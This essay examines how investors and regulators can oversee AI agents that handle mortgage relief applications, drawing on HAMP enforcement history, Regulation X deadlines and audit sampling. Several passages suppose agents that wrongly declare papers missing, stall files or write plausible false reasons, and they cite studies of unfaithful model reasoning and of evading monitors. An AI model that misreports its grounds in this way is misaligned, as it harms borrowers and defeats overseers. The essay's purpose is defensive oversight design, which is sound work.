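Regulation X closes part of this gap. Once the borrower has sent everything on the servicer's first list, the application is "facially complete". If the servicer later asks for something more, the borrower keeps the protection against foreclosure for a reasonable time while finding it, but the servicer's 30 days to decide restart when the new document arrives. If a borrower sends the last listed paper on March 16, the decision is due on April 15. If the agent then asks for one more bank statement on April 10 and receives it on April 20, the decision is due on May 20. Each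 new request can give the operator several more weeks, during which late fees may continue to build up.

A servicer may also offer a short-term repayment plan or forbearance based on an incomplete application, but it must then tell the borrower in writing that other options may exist and that the borrower can still complete the application. This exception helps people who need relief quickly. It also lets an operator offer the repayment plan first, and that plan gave the servicer its best first-year outcome on the example loan.

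Out-of-date documents get less attention. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, if someone takes over a house, for instance by inheritance, and their documents go out of date while the servicer is confirming their status, the servicer must identify which ones. An overseer could go further and judge whether a document is current as of the day the borrower sends it, so that the operator would gain nothing by waiting for it to expire. The investor would sometimes rely on slightly old income figures, but only because its own servicer was slow.

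### What the 2014 rules changed

Research suggests that these rules helped. *Aligning Incentives*, a study of two large sets of loan records, finds that they lowered the share of delinquent borrowers who lost their homes within three years and raised the share who caught up. The effect was larger on loans that were more likely to get a successful modification under the investor's policies, as would be expected if servicers had previously been foreclosing on borrowers who qualified for help. In its own assessment, published in January 2019, the CFPB estimated that without the rules at least 26,000 more of the borrowers who fell seriously behind in 2014 would have gone through foreclosure within three years.

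Neither result shows that the deadlines for handling documents were the cause. The same rules also made servicers wait until borrowers were 120 days behind to begin foreclosure, when they had typically begun after 90. *Aligning Incentives* also examines records from seven servicers, in which borrowers who reached 90 days behind became six percentage points less likely to have foreclosure started within two months. Some of that drop must come directly from the longer wait. The three-year results are harder to explain that way, though the extra month may have given some borrowers enough time to apply.

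The rules also did not stop servicers from mishandling applications. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Makes Temporary Revisions of Default Servicing Rules to Assist Borrowers* (2021) reports that servicers had invested heavily to comply and handled the pandemic far better than the 2008 crisis. But the CFPB still cited some of them for failing to evaluate borrowers who had submitted complete applications for pandemic forbearance.

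The deadlines may soon change. In July 2024 the CFPB proposed to drop the complete application, along with the ban on evading a full evaluation by making an offer on an incomplete one. Orrick's *Congressional report outlines CFPB’s final rule on mortgage servicing* (2025) describes the proposal as a new framework replacing the requirement that borrowers submit everything before the servicer evaluates them. Instead, a "review cycle" would begin when the borrower asked for help. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law-firm blog, the bureau's July 2026 agenda listed a final rule for August, apparently to make compliance cheaper. There was no sign of that rule by early December 2026, so the deadlines in the table still appear to apply. The only recent change is an interim rule in the Federal Register (2025) that removed exceptions made for the pandemic.

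Removing the requirement for a complete application would help borrowers because an operator could no longer hold up the whole process by calling a file incomplete. But the 30-day limit starts when the application is complete. If the final rule sets no other start date, an agent could leave a request open indefinitely without missing a deadline.

Federal examiners may also check less often. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes an internal CFPB memo of April 2025 that planned fewer examinations, and none where the states also have authority, unless the law requires one. In June 2026, an adviser to the bureau's director called a new servicing rule a top priority and said the bureau was still considering how to supervise companies' use of AI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026). An investor that depends on the current deadlines would be wise to put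 them in its own contract with the servicer.

### How an agent could repeat each tactic

An agent that reads uploaded documents, judges whether an application is complete, writes the case notes and drafts the refusal does the work of most of the people in the Bank of America statements. An agent could do the equivalent of each of the old tactics, and in most cases the cause could be a fault or a badly chosen target as well as an instruction.

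| Tactic | How an agent could repeat it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers declared missing | The upload tool drops a file, or the agent takes a blurred scan for a blank page | The borrower's receipt, compared with the stored original |
| Repeat requests | The agent asks again whenever an automatic check fails | A count of requests for each document, with the reason for each |
| Papers left to expire | The agent leaves a finished file in a queue until the pay slips are too old | The time the last paper arrived and the time of the decision |
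| Misapplied payments | The agent sets aside a trial payment that is a few cents short | The borrower's bank record beside the loan account |
| False reasons | The agent writes a plausible reason after reaching its decision | The rule, the figures and the page that support the reason |
| Wrong dates | The letter keeps the date of the draft | The time recorded by the mail or email service |

Case notes need particular care because employees and later runs of the agent rely on them. Suppose the agent misreads a pay slip and writes "income documents not received" in the notes. The next day, another run reads the note and asks the borrower for the slip again without opening the upload. An employee who reviews the file then sees two entries that agree. After a month there may be five, all based on the same misreading. The operator should require the agent to check the original document before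 every request or refusal, and to use earlier notes only to find it.

An agent can also act before it has learned enough about the case. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. The simulated customers revealed the facts gradually, depending on how the agent replied. The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did much better when they had the customer's full information from the start. Acting early favoured the customer in these tests, but a relief agent with a target for short calls might offer a repayment plan before hearing that the borrower had lost a job.

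A written procedure helped in the same experiment. On a five-point scale of how fairly the agent handled the complaint, GPT-5 scored 3.45 without the procedure and 3.92 with it. When Ng and colleagues added guidance from cases, it scored only 3.58, and the three other models showed the same pattern. GPT-5 was also the main scorer, so it was grading its own work, and mortgage files are longer and more technical than hotel complaints, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of giving a relief agent past cases, especially cases from years when the servicer was refusing people improperly.

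### A record the operator cannot rewrite

Under Regulation X, servicers already have a duty to give the staff who help delinquent borrowers a complete payment history and everything the borrower has sent in writing. That duty relies on the servicer's file being accurate. If the operator could gain from a gap in the file, the overseer needs evidence from outside the operator's control.

The most valuable safeguard is a receipt that the borrower keeps. When a borrower uploads a pay slip, the upload system should immediately send back a message with the document's name, the number of pages and the exact time. It should do this before the agent assesses the document, so that the borrower can still prove delivery if the agent misreads it. Borrowers who send paper or visit an office need a receipt too, since they may well find it hardest to prove their case later.

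The operator should keep the original file unchanged and store the agent's reading of it separately. If the agent records a monthly income of $4,400, it should cite the pages it used. A reviewer can then open the pay slips and check whether the agent counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, which a summary alone would not show.

Times and entries need protection against later editing. One established method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the one before:

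*hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, time of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Here *H* is the public formula that produces the hash, a short code. If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, entry 51 no longer matches it, and the mismatch carries through to the end of the log. An operator could still recalculate the chain from entry 50 onwards. To stop that, the operator sends the latest hash to the overseer every day. The overseer needs to keep only one hash per day, and borrowers' papers stay in the operator's system.

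This method proves that nobody has changed an entry since the overseer received the day's code, but not that the entry was true. If an agent falsely writes "no pay slip received" at 10:02, the log will preserve the false entry. The operator could also drop an upload before it reached the log. The borrower's receipt would reveal either problem, as long as someone asks the borrower for it. For letters, the overseer can compare the printed date with the mailing company's records, a check that would have revealed Ocwen's error within weeks.

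For each decision, the record should also include the system prompt in force, the exact model version and settings, and any manuals or stored notes the agent consulted. Without these, nobody can repeat the decision. An operator that considers its prompt confidential can give it to the overseer without publishing it. Through its framework, Fannie Mae already asks servicers to disclose their uses of AI on request.

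Privacy is a more serious concern because a full record contains medical letters, bank statements and conversations about divorce or death. The operator should limit who can open the originals and delete them after a fixed period, but only once the borrower's time to appeal or sue has passed. Wells Fargo found in 2018 that an error it had first noticed in 2013 was still causing it to deny people modifications, so records kept for only a year or two would have been of little use to the first people denied.

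### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Regulation X requires the servicer to give the specific reason or reasons for refusing each modification. If the servicer stopped at the first condition the borrower failed, it must say that it did not evaluate the others. The CFPB's interpretation adds that a servicer that refuses based on the NPV test must list the figures it used.

"Your income does not meet program guidelines" gives a borrower nothing to check. To give a useful reason, the servicer would tell the borrower who pays $1,300 a month that it counted $4,400 of monthly income, including average overtime from twelve months of pay slips. It would add that the payment is therefore 29.5 percent of income and that the program requires more than 31 percent. A borrower whose overtime has ended could then see at once what went wrong. Every refusal should rest on at least one reason that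 the borrower can check in this way, and if the operator raises a different reason during an appeal, the borrower should get a new chance to answer it.

The specific reason a language model gives for a decision may not be what caused it, however fluent the explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. If an operator's targets influenced a relief agent in the same way, the case notes might well leave them out.

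Those models are old, and later ones may be more open. But the 2026 experiments give little reason to expect this, since So's models dismissed risks they had acknowledged, and the agents in KnownLieBench misstated policies they had earlier described correctly.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, those steps are informative. Their models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help. This is some reason for optimism, but many of the judgments that get an application refused are easy. A model can call a scan unreadable without written reasoning, so whatever it writes about the scan could be an afterthought.

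The safest approach is not to let the agent write the reason for a refusal. The agent extracts the income, the payment and the dates, then fixed code applies the written rule and fills in the letter with the condition that failed. The stated reason is then the actual cause of the refusal, provided that the extracted figures are right, which a reviewer can check against the original documents. The agent can still explain the letter to the borrower in plainer words, but that conversation should be recorded in case the explanation differs from the letter.

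When an agent must still use judgment, such as deciding whether a document is good enough, an overseer can test its stated reason by fixing the problem it cited and running it again. Suppose an operator's agent has closed 200 files, giving a missing bank statement as the reason. The overseer adds a valid statement to a copy of each file and reruns the agent with the same prompt and model version. In 160 cases the agent now goes on to a decision, but in the other 40 it asks for something else. Some of those 40 files may have had a second real gap, but the first notice should have listed it. If the agent finds a new gap each time the overseer fills the last one, the missing documents were not the real reason it closed the file.

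### Why few borrowers appeal a false answer

The federal right of appeal is a limited safeguard, even though borrowers know their own circumstances and have every reason to object. It covers only refusals of a modification after a complete application. A borrower whose file the agent has closed as incomplete can send the servicer a notice of error but has no refusal to appeal. Tactics that rely on missing documents therefore also keep borrowers out of the appeals process.

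Even borrowers who can appeal won't do so unless they suspect that something is wrong. In KnownLieBench, trusting customers noticed fewer than half as many false claims as suspicious customers did. Someone who believes that the program excludes anyone with irregular overtime will look for another way to pay or prepare to move out. Gordon and her colleagues described callers who were told that their applications were under review when nobody had worked on them for months, which left the callers with no decision to contest.

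The number of appeals can mislead an overseer. Suppose one operator wrongly refuses 100 borrowers and gives them vague reasons, which annoy people. Forty appeal and 30 win. A second operator wrongly refuses 300, and its agent gives each of them a polite, detailed and false explanation. Fifteen appeal and ten win. Judged by successful appeals, the second operator looks three times better, although it has wronged three times as many people.

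The appeal can fail for the same reason as the application. Regulation X requires different personnel to review it, which made sense when the first decision came from a person who might have a habit or grudge. The rule predates relief agents and doesn't settle whether a second run of the same model would count as different personnel. A second run would probably repeat the first one's mistakes. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's notes does little better, because a mistaken note that a pay slip never arrived is as convincing on appeal as it was the first time. The reviewer should start from the borrower's receipts and the original documents, and see the agent's notes only after reaching a view.

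The letter can also help borrowers notice a false answer. It should list the main figures the operator used and every document it holds, with the date each arrived. Borrowers can't judge the program's rules well, but they know whether they sent a February pay slip and roughly what they earn. Some borrowers never appeal, so the overseer has to contact some of them and compare their receipts with the operator's file.

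## Giving the overseer power over the operator

An overseer who finds a wrongful denial needs the power to make the operator correct it and to penalize the operator for any further ones. Under HAMP, Treasury had much of this power. It paid the servicers, could send inspectors to read their files, and published ratings of their work. It still struggled to stop violations from recurring, partly because it could not easily do without the servicers.

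### What the HAMP contract allowed

Servicers joined HAMP voluntarily, and Treasury was not their regulator. The Treasury Department's *Making Home Affordable* (2012), a performance report, explains that Treasury could not fine them. Treasury could only use its powers under the contract, mainly ordering corrections and withholding payments. Fannie Mae signed the contracts and paid out the money on Treasury's behalf, while a separate division of Freddie Mac checked compliance. These checks covered only loans that neither company owned or guaranteed.

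Nationstar's contract, the Treasury Department's *Commitment to Purchase Financial Instrument and Servicer Participation Agreement*, gave its overseers broad powers on paper. Freddie Mac could visit without warning and carry out a full audit on 30 days' notice. Nationstar had to keep its records for at least seven years, with a copy of any software needed to read them. It also had to review its own controls every quarter and certify its compliance every year. If Nationstar broke the contract, Fannie Mae could reduce its payments, withhold them until the problem was fixed, demand earlier payments back, order more inspections or end the agreement.

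These powers worked better against wrong approvals than against wrong refusals. The contract's first ground for default is failure to meet a material obligation, and its only example is a servicer that modifies a loan without making sure the borrower qualifies. A wrongful denial could also be a breach, but Fannie Mae could demand repayment only for modifications that the breach had affected. When a servicer wrongly refused a borrower, there was no modification, so Treasury had no payment to reclaim. Treasury could still reduce its other payments to the servicer, but a servicer worried about repayment had a reason to refuse doubtful cases.

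Treasury could change the inspection rules and penalties on its own. But if it changed who qualified or how much it paid, each servicer had at least 30 days to opt out of the change. Treasury therefore had to keep the servicers willing to take part while it policed them.

### Ratings and withheld payments

Freddie Mac's reviewers re-decided a sample of each large servicer's cases. A servicer met the benchmarks in the 2012 report if the reviewers disagreed with fewer than 4 percent of its decisions and had to leave fewer than 10 percent undecided. The reviewers also recalculated income, and their figure had to be within 5 percent of the servicer's in more than 95 percent of loans. Treasury published the results, giving each servicer one, two or three stars for each highlighted activity and rating its overall need for improvement as minor, moderate or substantial.

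The benchmarks usefully tested actual decisions, but they tolerated more than twice as many unverifiable decisions as wrong ones. A servicer could therefore do better by losing a document than by keeping one that proved it wrong. An overseer of a relief agent should count any refusal that nobody can verify as a wrongful denial until the operator shows otherwise.

Treasury published the first ratings in June 2011 and found that four of the ten largest servicers needed substantial improvement, according to the federal housing department's *Obama Administration Releases May Housing Scorecard* (2011). Treasury began withholding payments from Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. It kept paying the fourth, Ocwen, because a large group of newly acquired loans had hurt its results. The three banks had received $24 million from the program the month before, according to the Los Angeles Times'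 *3 big banks lose mortgage modification incentives* (2011), which called the withholding the first major punitive action against banks in HAMP.

American Banker's *Treasury Clamps Down On Foreclosures* reports that Wells Fargo objected that the review covered work a year or more old and ignored its recent improvements. JPMorgan said much the same. Treasury acknowledged that its reviews covered past work and that a servicer might already be fixing the problems they found.

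Wells Fargo's rating rose to "moderate" in the next assessment, DS News reported, while Treasury kept withholding money from the other two. After the third assessment, Treasury threatened to cut JPMorgan's payments permanently unless the bank dealt with problems left over from earlier quarters (quoted in American Banker's *Treasury Says JPMorgan Must Improve Hamp Performance*). By the fourth, JPMorgan had also reached "moderate", but Treasury said only that it had "made progress" on the earlier problems.

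Treasury did not carry out the threat. In March 2012 it released $81.7 million to Bank of America and $89.1 million to JPMorgan. American Banker's *Treasury to Pay B of A, JPMorgan $171M in Withheld Foreclosure-Prevention Incentives* says the banks had fixed their problems. HuffPost attributed the release to a $25 billion settlement over foreclosure abuses, which the federal government and 49 state attorneys general had just reached with the five largest servicers. Treasury's statement supports HuffPost, because it describes the release as part of the settlement. The banks' ratings had also improved, so both explanations may be partly true. Either way, Treasury's leverage over HAMP decisions had become part of the bargaining over a much larger deal.

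Withholding money is a weak penalty if the servicer expects to get it back. If the $170.8 million built up evenly over the nine months, the average dollar arrived four and a half months late. The delay then cost the two banks about $3.2 million together, or less than 2 percent of the money, assuming they could borrow at 5 percent, the rate in the earlier loan example. The bad publicity may well have hurt them more.

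CitiMortgage had a similar experience. Treasury could have withheld the company's payments in late 2013 but chose not to, according to *Treasury Criticizes CitiMortgage on HAMP Servicing* (Ivey, 2013). It withheld them the following year. In *Making Home Affordable* (2014), Treasury announced that it would release one servicer's money after that servicer's rating improved from "substantial" to "moderate". *Major Servicers Improving, Save for Ocwen* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2014) identifies the servicer as CitiMortgage.

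It is hard to tell whether withholding changed how servicers behaved. Treasury withheld payments from Bank of America and JPMorgan for the same nine months. By 2016, its reviewers had found no income errors at JPMorgan for a year, but in the same period they found 49 at Bank of America, in samples of 100 files a quarter. SIGTARP's *Taxpayers on the Hook for Billions of TARP Dollars* reports these figures and is otherwise very critical of both banks. Something other than the withheld money must explain much of the difference.

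### Whether repeated violations should stop payment

SIGTARP thought Treasury was far too lenient. When Treasury found that a servicer had wrongly removed someone from HAMP, it made the servicer put them back. In the second quarter of 2016, it found that Ocwen had wrongly removed two borrowers whose payments it had failed to credit properly. Treasury judged the errors "not indicative of a systemic condition" and required no wider correction. Yet it had found Ocwen misapplying payments every year since 2014, and in 2013 federal and state authorities had brought an action against Ocwen partly over the same fault.

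SIGTARP wanted Treasury to respond to each violation it found by examining more files, making the servicer search for other victims, and requiring new controls. It also wanted Treasury to withhold payment from any servicer that committed the same kind of violation in several quarters. SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2017) calculated that Treasury had paid six large servicers $448 million for quarters in which it had rated them as needing substantial improvement. SIGTARP had recommended that Treasury keep such money permanently. The total may include money the servicers passed on to investors and homeowners, which Treasury's policy was to keep paying, so the amount Treasury could fairly have kept may be smaller.

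Treasury replied that its approach was working. National Mortgage News' *Treasury, Servicers* (2015) reports a July 2015 letter in which Mark McArdle, who ran Treasury's homeownership office, pointed to significant improvement in servicers' compliance, including in their decisions to refuse relief. The average denial rate had fallen from 82 percent in 2012 to 63 percent by April 2015. The drop is weak evidence of better compliance, because Treasury had loosened the eligibility conditions in 2012 and later simplified the paperwork. Those changes would have lowered the denial rate even if servicers had made just as many mistakes.

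A better argument for Treasury's caution is that punishing a servicer by cutting off its future bonuses would have recreated the incentive the bonuses were meant to overcome. On the earlier example loan, HAMP's bonuses make a successful modification pay the servicer more in the first year than a repayment plan. Without them, the repayment plan pays about $912 more, before counting staff time. A servicer that lost its future bonuses would have had that much reason to steer each borrower to a repayment plan.

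A penalty for past refusals avoids this problem. To discourage a wrongful denial, it has to satisfy:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *g* is what the operator gains from the denial, *p* is the chance that the overseer finds it, and *F* is the penalty for each denial found. With a gain of $912 and a 2 percent chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $45,600. Making the servicer reinstate the borrower is far too small a penalty, because it costs little more than the work the servicer should have done in the first place. But if each discovery leads to a search that uncovers half of all such denials, *p* rises to 50 percent and a penalty of about $1,830 is enough.

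SIGTARP's demand for wider searches was therefore probably more valuable than its demand to stop payment. Such a search can be quick with a relief agent, since the overseer can rerun every file that the same prompt and model version handled. The servicer should pay for the search but not run it. SIGTARP made a similar recommendation for wrongful removals from HAMP, and there is good reason to follow it, because Wells Fargo wrongly concluded in 2013 that its software error had harmed nobody.

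### Servicers that Treasury could not replace

Treasury's strongest contractual power, ending a servicer's participation, was also the hardest to use. Borrowers do not choose their servicer and cannot leave one that decides relief badly. Treasury could not move them either, because the right to service a loan comes from the contract with the investor. If Treasury had expelled a servicer, it would have kept paying investors and borrowers for existing modifications, but that servicer's new applicants would have lost access to the program.

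The threat to expel the largest servicers from HAMP was hard to believe because it would have punished a large share of the people the program was supposed to help. At the end of 2011, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo handled the loans of about 407,000 of the 885,000 delinquent borrowers whom Treasury estimated to be eligible, or 46 percent. Servicing remained concentrated after the program closed to applicants. In 2021, according to SIGTARP, 14 of the 118 remaining servicers were to handle 87 percent of the money still to be paid. Treasury reviewed only those 14 and relied on the other 104 to report on themselves.

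Other authorities could impose penalties that Treasury could not. In December 2020 the CFPB, state attorneys general and state regulators brought an action in which Nationstar paid $86.3 million, about $750 per borrower, for mistreating more than 115,000 borrowers. The misconduct included mishandling applications for modifications and failing to credit payments on time. SIGTARP compares this sum with the $1.6 billion that Treasury had distributed to Nationstar, investors and homeowners under HAMP, including $88 million in fiscal year 2020.

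By that measure, Nationstar paid about 5 percent of the HAMP money that passed through it. That figure understates the penalty, because Nationstar did not keep most of the $1.6 billion. Across all of HAMP, servicers kept about 18 percent of what Treasury paid. If Nationstar kept the same share, it kept roughly $290 million, and the action cost it about 30 percent of that. But the action also covered conduct outside HAMP, so the comparison should include Nationstar's other income from those loans. The delay is easier to judge, because some of the conduct dated from 2011 and 2012, which means some borrowers waited eight years or more.

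Criminal investigators were more successful in exposing deliberate refusals. SIGTARP's investigation of SunTrust found that the bank had refused HAMP applicants in bulk and lied to Treasury about the reasons. It had piled so many unopened application packages in one room that the floor buckled. SunTrust avoided prosecution through an agreement under which, SIGTARP says, it paid $225 million in restitution. In such cases, prosecutors must show that someone lied or intended to defraud, which may be difficult when an agent produces a false reason that no employee asked for.

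Authorities also failed to share what they knew. SIGTARP noted in 2021 that other regulators were probably unaware of Treasury's findings about particular servicers, because Treasury did not publish them. By then Treasury had also stopped reporting on individual servicers' performance. An investor that finds a fault in a relief agent should be free to tell the regulator and other investors, and its contract with the operator should say so.

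### Five parties behind one AI decision

Treasury already relied on two intermediaries to oversee a servicer. A relief agent adds at least two more companies on the servicer's side. The servicer may buy the agent from a software supplier, which may build it on another company's language model. The division of control below is typical, but contracts can change it.

| Party | Whom it instructs | Records it can usually see | What it can stop |
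|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that funds or guarantees relief | The servicer, through program rules | Regular reports, and case files on request | Its payments, or the servicer's place in the program |
| Investor | The servicer, through the servicing contract | Loan-level results, and files if the contract allows | The servicer's right to handle its loans |
| Servicer | The supplier, and the agent through the system prompt | The borrower's papers, the agent's notes and the loan account | The agent, immediately |
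| Software supplier | The agent, through its design, tools and default settings | Conversations and logs, possibly from many servicers | Its product, for one customer or all of them |
| Model developer | The model, through training and usage rules | Prompts and answers, if the contract lets it keep them | Access to the model or to one version of it |

The servicer sees the most and can act fastest, but it may profit from the errors. The public body and the investor, which have the most reason to object, usually see the least. If a new model version started treating seasonal pay as unreliable, the developer would have no borrower files to check, and the supplier might notice only that cases closed sooner. The servicer would see fewer modifications, which might benefit it. The investor might not notice until foreclosure losses rose a year or two later.

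An overseer can close some of these gaps by contract. Nationstar's HAMP contract treated fraud or recklessness by its contractors and subcontractors as a default by Nationstar. The same clause should cover the supplier and the model developer, so that the servicer can't avoid responsibility by blaming them. The duty to keep software is harder to apply to AI models. A servicer that uses a model over the internet has no copy to keep, so it needs the developer to promise that the exact version will remain available for as long as borrowers can challenge its decisions. If the developer won't promise this, an open model that the servicer can store may be the safer choice, even if it performs slightly worse.

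Several large servicers may also depend on the same AI supplier. If the overseer ordered that supplier to switch off its product, relief could stop for all of their borrowers at once, so the overseer might hesitate for the same reason that Treasury did. The overseer should ask each servicer which supplier and model it depends on, and how it would keep deciding cases without them.

### What the rules in force in late 2026 require

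Current AI rules give overseers of servicers more information than power. Under Freddie Mac's framework, auditors could check whether an agent refused the right people, but they could also confirm only that the servicer has its policies and controls in place. Fannie Mae's framework relies on policies and disclosure. Both companies have strong leverage if they choose to use it, because a servicer that loses their approval loses a great deal of business.

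Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to give specific reasons for an adverse action, such as refusing credit. But its definition of adverse action excludes action a creditor takes on an account in connection with a default or delinquency. Most people who ask for mortgage relief are already behind, so their right to a reason comes mainly from Regulation X. Regulation B may still cover someone who is up to date but expects to miss a payment. The Act also bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other protected characteristics, but a servicer that refused relief to any borrower whenever refusal was more profitable might not violate that ban.

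Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 AI act that would have required companies using AI in lending decisions to assess the system's impact and review it every year for discrimination. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. An overseer can't yet use either version. Even the original was aimed at unfair treatment of protected groups, not at decisions that favour the operator.

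| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Check of outcomes or procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac's AI framework | In force for servicers of its loans | Procedures and audits; the audits could include outcomes |
| Fannie Mae's AI framework | In force for servicers of its loans | Procedures, with disclosure on request |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force, but the duty to give reasons leaves out most delinquent borrowers | Reasons for each decision, and a ban on discriminatory outcomes |
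| Colorado's AI law | Replacement due in January 2027 | Mainly procedures |

None of these rules specifically requires anyone to decide a sample of refusals again, as Freddie Mac's reviewers did for HAMP in 2011. An investor or public funder that wants this check has to require it in its own contract and specify who pays and what happens if the agent fails.

### Which lever to use, and when

Each of the overseer's levers can fail in a way that the HAMP record makes fairly easy to predict.

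| Lever | How it fails | What would make it work better |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold payment | The operator expects the money back, or loses its reason to grant relief | Keep a fixed amount for each past wrongful denial, and go on paying for new modifications |
| Recover money | A refused borrower generated no payment to recover | Set a charge for wrongful denials in the contract |
| Suspend the agent | Applications pile up while late fees accrue | Require trained staff in reserve, and pause foreclosures and late fees |
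| Liability | Cases take years, and each company blames the next | Make the servicer answer to the borrower first, then let it sue its supplier |
| Transfer the decision | The new decider gets an incomplete file | Give the overseer its own copy of each file from the start |

The overseer should decide what will trigger a penalty before any violation occurs. Treasury decided whether to withhold payments "after considering all relevant factors", and it decided in favour of Ocwen in 2011 and CitiMortgage in 2013. Ocwen's excuse was reasonable, since it had only just taken over the loans. But the more discretion an overseer keeps, the more its decision will depend on how badly it needs the operator. A contract could state, for example, that if a second audit finds the same kind of error, an independent search for other victims begins automatically. The overseer could still waive the penalty,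 but it would have to publish its reasons.

Suspending the agent needs particular care because the operator can profit from delay. In 2016 Bank of America had about 28,000 HAMP applications waiting and was deciding some 3,100 a month, and SIGTARP estimated that an applicant could wait eight months. A servicer that had let most of its staff go after introducing an agent could easily end up with a worse backlog if the agent were suspended. The overseer can often suspend only the agent's power to refuse. The agent then continues to collect documents and approve clear cases, while people handle every proposed refusal. Wrong approvals could still harm investors in the meantime, so the overseer should check approvals too.

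Moving the loans to another servicer is slower and can also harm borrowers. In HAMP, some servicers transferred a mortgage without its HAMP papers. The new servicer didn't know that the loan had been modified, so the borrower's payments looked too small. Borrowers who had done everything right could lose their lower interest rate, or their place in the program, because of a transfer they hadn't arranged.

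It may be better to leave the loan with the operator and move only the decision. Treasury could hardly have hired enough underwriters in 2011 to take over from Bank of America. An investor in 2026 could keep a second agent ready, tested on the same files as the operator's agent, and send it the applications if the operator failed an audit. People would still have to handle the uncertain cases. The operator would still collect payments and receive most of the documents, so it could influence the result through the file. But the overseer could credibly threaten to take the decision away, because borrowers would have somewhere else to apply.

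## Sampling case files and reading the error rate

An overseer needs to know roughly how many wrongful denials an operator makes before it can charge the operator for them or take away its power to decide. Under HAMP, Treasury's reviewers estimated this by reading a sample of files at each large servicer every quarter, then compared the error rate with a pass mark. Such samples usually reveal a common error, but they give only a rough idea of how many borrowers it has harmed.

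### The second look

Phyllis Caldwell told a Senate committee that Treasury's reviewers at Freddie Mac checked the servicers with the most potentially eligible borrowers about once a month, and smaller ones at least twice a year (*Written Testimony of Phyllis Caldwell*, 2010). By 2015 the reviewers were testing 400 to 600 files a quarter at each of the largest servicers, against as many as 60 criteria, according to U.S. Treasury's *Making Home Affordable Program Performance Report Second Quarter 2015* (2015). That total covered several tests, so each had a much smaller sample. SIGTARP's *Taxpayers on the Hook for Billions of TARP Dollars to Be Paid* mentions samples of 150 files for refusals, 100 for income calculations, 100 for removals from the program and 25 for one type of notice.

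In the test of refusals, called the "second look", the reviewers took loans that had not received a permanent modification and judged independently whether the servicer had made the right decision. They drew their samples at random, partly from the servicer's records of loans in default, so the sample could include people who had never received an application. Nationstar had failed to offer applications to some of its borrowers, and a sample of only formal refusals would have missed them.

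The early results were poor. At some of the largest servicers, including Bank of America and CitiMortgage, reviewers disagreed with the decision or could not tell why it was made in 15 to 20 percent of cases, according to Woodstock Institute's *HAMP servicer assessment shows widespread errors, potentially eligible homeowners being denied*. The *July 2011 Quarterly Report to Congress* (2011) adds that four servicers had an unacceptably high number of refusals that the documents did not explain.

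Some of these findings changed after the reviewers went back to the servicers. U.S. Treasury's *Making Home Affordable Program Servicer Performance Report Through February 2011* (2011) reported that 15.6 percent of cases were undetermined, and the reviewers cleared half of these once the servicers sent more information. They also cleared 43 percent of the cases in which they had first disagreed with the servicer. "Cleared" could mean that the servicer had been right all along, in which case the early error rates were too high, or that it had since corrected its decision, in which case they were about right.

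U.S. Treasury (2013) reported that the average rate of disagreement at the top servicers had dropped below 1 percent by early 2013. That figure left out the undetermined cases. In the second quarter of 2015 Treasury combined disagreements and undetermined cases into one measure with a pass mark of 2 percent, so a servicer could no longer improve its score by losing a document. On the new measure, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Select Portfolio Servicing each scored 0.5 percent, and Nationstar scored 9.5 percent.

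Even a low score shows only that the servicer's decisions matched its files, which could themselves be wrong.

### Borrowers removed while they were still paying

The reviewers also checked whether servicers had removed the right people from the program. Each quarter, they read 100 files from each large servicer, all for borrowers the servicer had reported as redefaulting. SIGTARP's *Mortgage Servicers Have Wrongfully Terminated Homeowners Out of the HAMP Program* (2016) covers the checks from October 2014 to September 2015. Six of the seven largest servicers had removed at least one borrower who should have stayed.

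The reviewers found 15 such borrowers at Wells Fargo, nine at Ocwen and eight at Nationstar. They found one each at Bank of America, CitiMortgage and JPMorgan, and none at Select Portfolio Servicing. Wells Fargo's errors were mostly misapplied payments. Ocwen had left some payments in a holding account instead of crediting them to the mortgage, and had mishandled borrowers who stayed one or two payments behind.

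The two wrongful removals at Ocwen that Treasury declined to call systemic in mid-2016 came from another sample of 100 files. Servicers similarly defended themselves by calling such findings statistically insignificant. SIGTARP replied that Treasury had never chosen its sample sizes for statistical significance, and that breaking the rules for even one homeowner was unacceptable. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what we can infer about the thousands of unread files from two errors in 100.

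### What 25, 100 or 150 files can show

Suppose a servicer makes the wrong decision in a share *p* of its cases, and an overseer picks *n* files at random. The chance that any one file is correct is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| True error rate | 25 files | 100 files | 150 files | 400 files |
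|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If a servicer gets one case in 50 wrong, an overseer who reads 25 files will more often than not see no errors, while one who reads 150 will nearly always see at least one. Treasury's samples of 100 and 150 files were therefore quite good for detecting that a fault existed, if it was reasonably common.

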